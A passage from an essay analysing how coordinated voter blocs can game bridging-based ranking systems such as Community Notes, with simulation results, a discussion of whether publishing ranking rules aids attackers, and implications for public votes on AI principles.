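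Without a bloc, completeness was 0.815. The simulation then gave a quarter of the electorate to a bloc that pushed the same few reasons, and varied how many members shared each argument:

| Members sharing an argument | Arguments from the bloc | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.373 |
| 5 | 97 | 0.530 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.612 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.722 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.759 |

When 50 members backed each argument, completeness fell only from 0.815 to 0.759. The bloc lowers completeness by filling places on voters' lists, and an argument fills one place however many people endorse it. Members who endorse someone else's argument instead of adding their own therefore fill no extra places. In Community Notes, by contrast, a bloc wants to change the status of one note, and each additional rating of that note can help.

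Syed and colleagues' conclusion that coordination is "strictly counterproductive" is true only of sharing arguments. The members who posted separately were also coordinating in the ordinary sense, since they all repeated the same few reasons, and they cut completeness by more than half. Equally active members with varied reasons reduced it only to 0.753, so repetition caused most of the damage. Merging near-duplicates, as moderators did in the vote behind Anthropic's public constitution, would remove much of that damage, but the proposed system is designed not to interpret the content of arguments.

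Completeness also doesn't measure whether a bloc can get every voter to see one misleading argument, which the bloc may care about more. It could succeed while the lists still covered nearly all the other reasons. The voters were also simulated, and the model assumes that nobody has more than one identity.

### What publishing the rules gives away

All the studies of Community Notes described here rely on code and data that X publishes, and a bloc can use the same material to work out which notes it could influence. Selvam and colleagues see no way to prevent this without giving up transparency. Syed and colleagues are less worried because their ranking discounts a link between arguments unless many different people assert it. This kept completeness at 0.373 instead of 0.224 in the worst case above. They argue that an adversary who reads the rule learns only that the attack would take a lot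 of resources.

This argument works for defences that hold up even when attackers understand them. A bloc that knows a rule counts distinct, verified people still has to recruit them, and one that knows X samples raters at random still can't choose who is asked. The argument works less well for a score that depends on estimated viewpoints, because a bloc can read the code to learn which combinations of ratings the model will wrongly count as agreement.

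The same applies to a developer who uses a bridging algorithm to choose principles for an AI. Publishing the votes and the formula would let outsiders check whether a principle had broad support or staff had favoured it. It would also let a bloc see how close a rival principle was to the cut-off. If the Community Notes results carry over, the bloc would find it easier to keep a principle out than to get one in. If the developer published only after voting closed, the bloc would not have that information during the current round but could use it in the next.

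Secrecy would give the developer only limited protection, since marking down a rival requires no data, and it would hinder independent testing. In its 2026 opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asks Meta to test its version for gaming and to give researchers access to data. The Board advises against an early launch in countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and expects AI to make such networks easier to run.

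Organisers of a consultation also have less data on each participant than X has. Contributors to Community Notes may rate hundreds of notes over months, which helps X to estimate their viewpoints and to notice accounts that always act together. Participants in the vote on Anthropic's public constitution each cast far fewer votes. A developer running such a consultation could use X's sampling check, by asking a fresh random sample to vote on the principles that are about to pass and holding back any whose support drops sharply.
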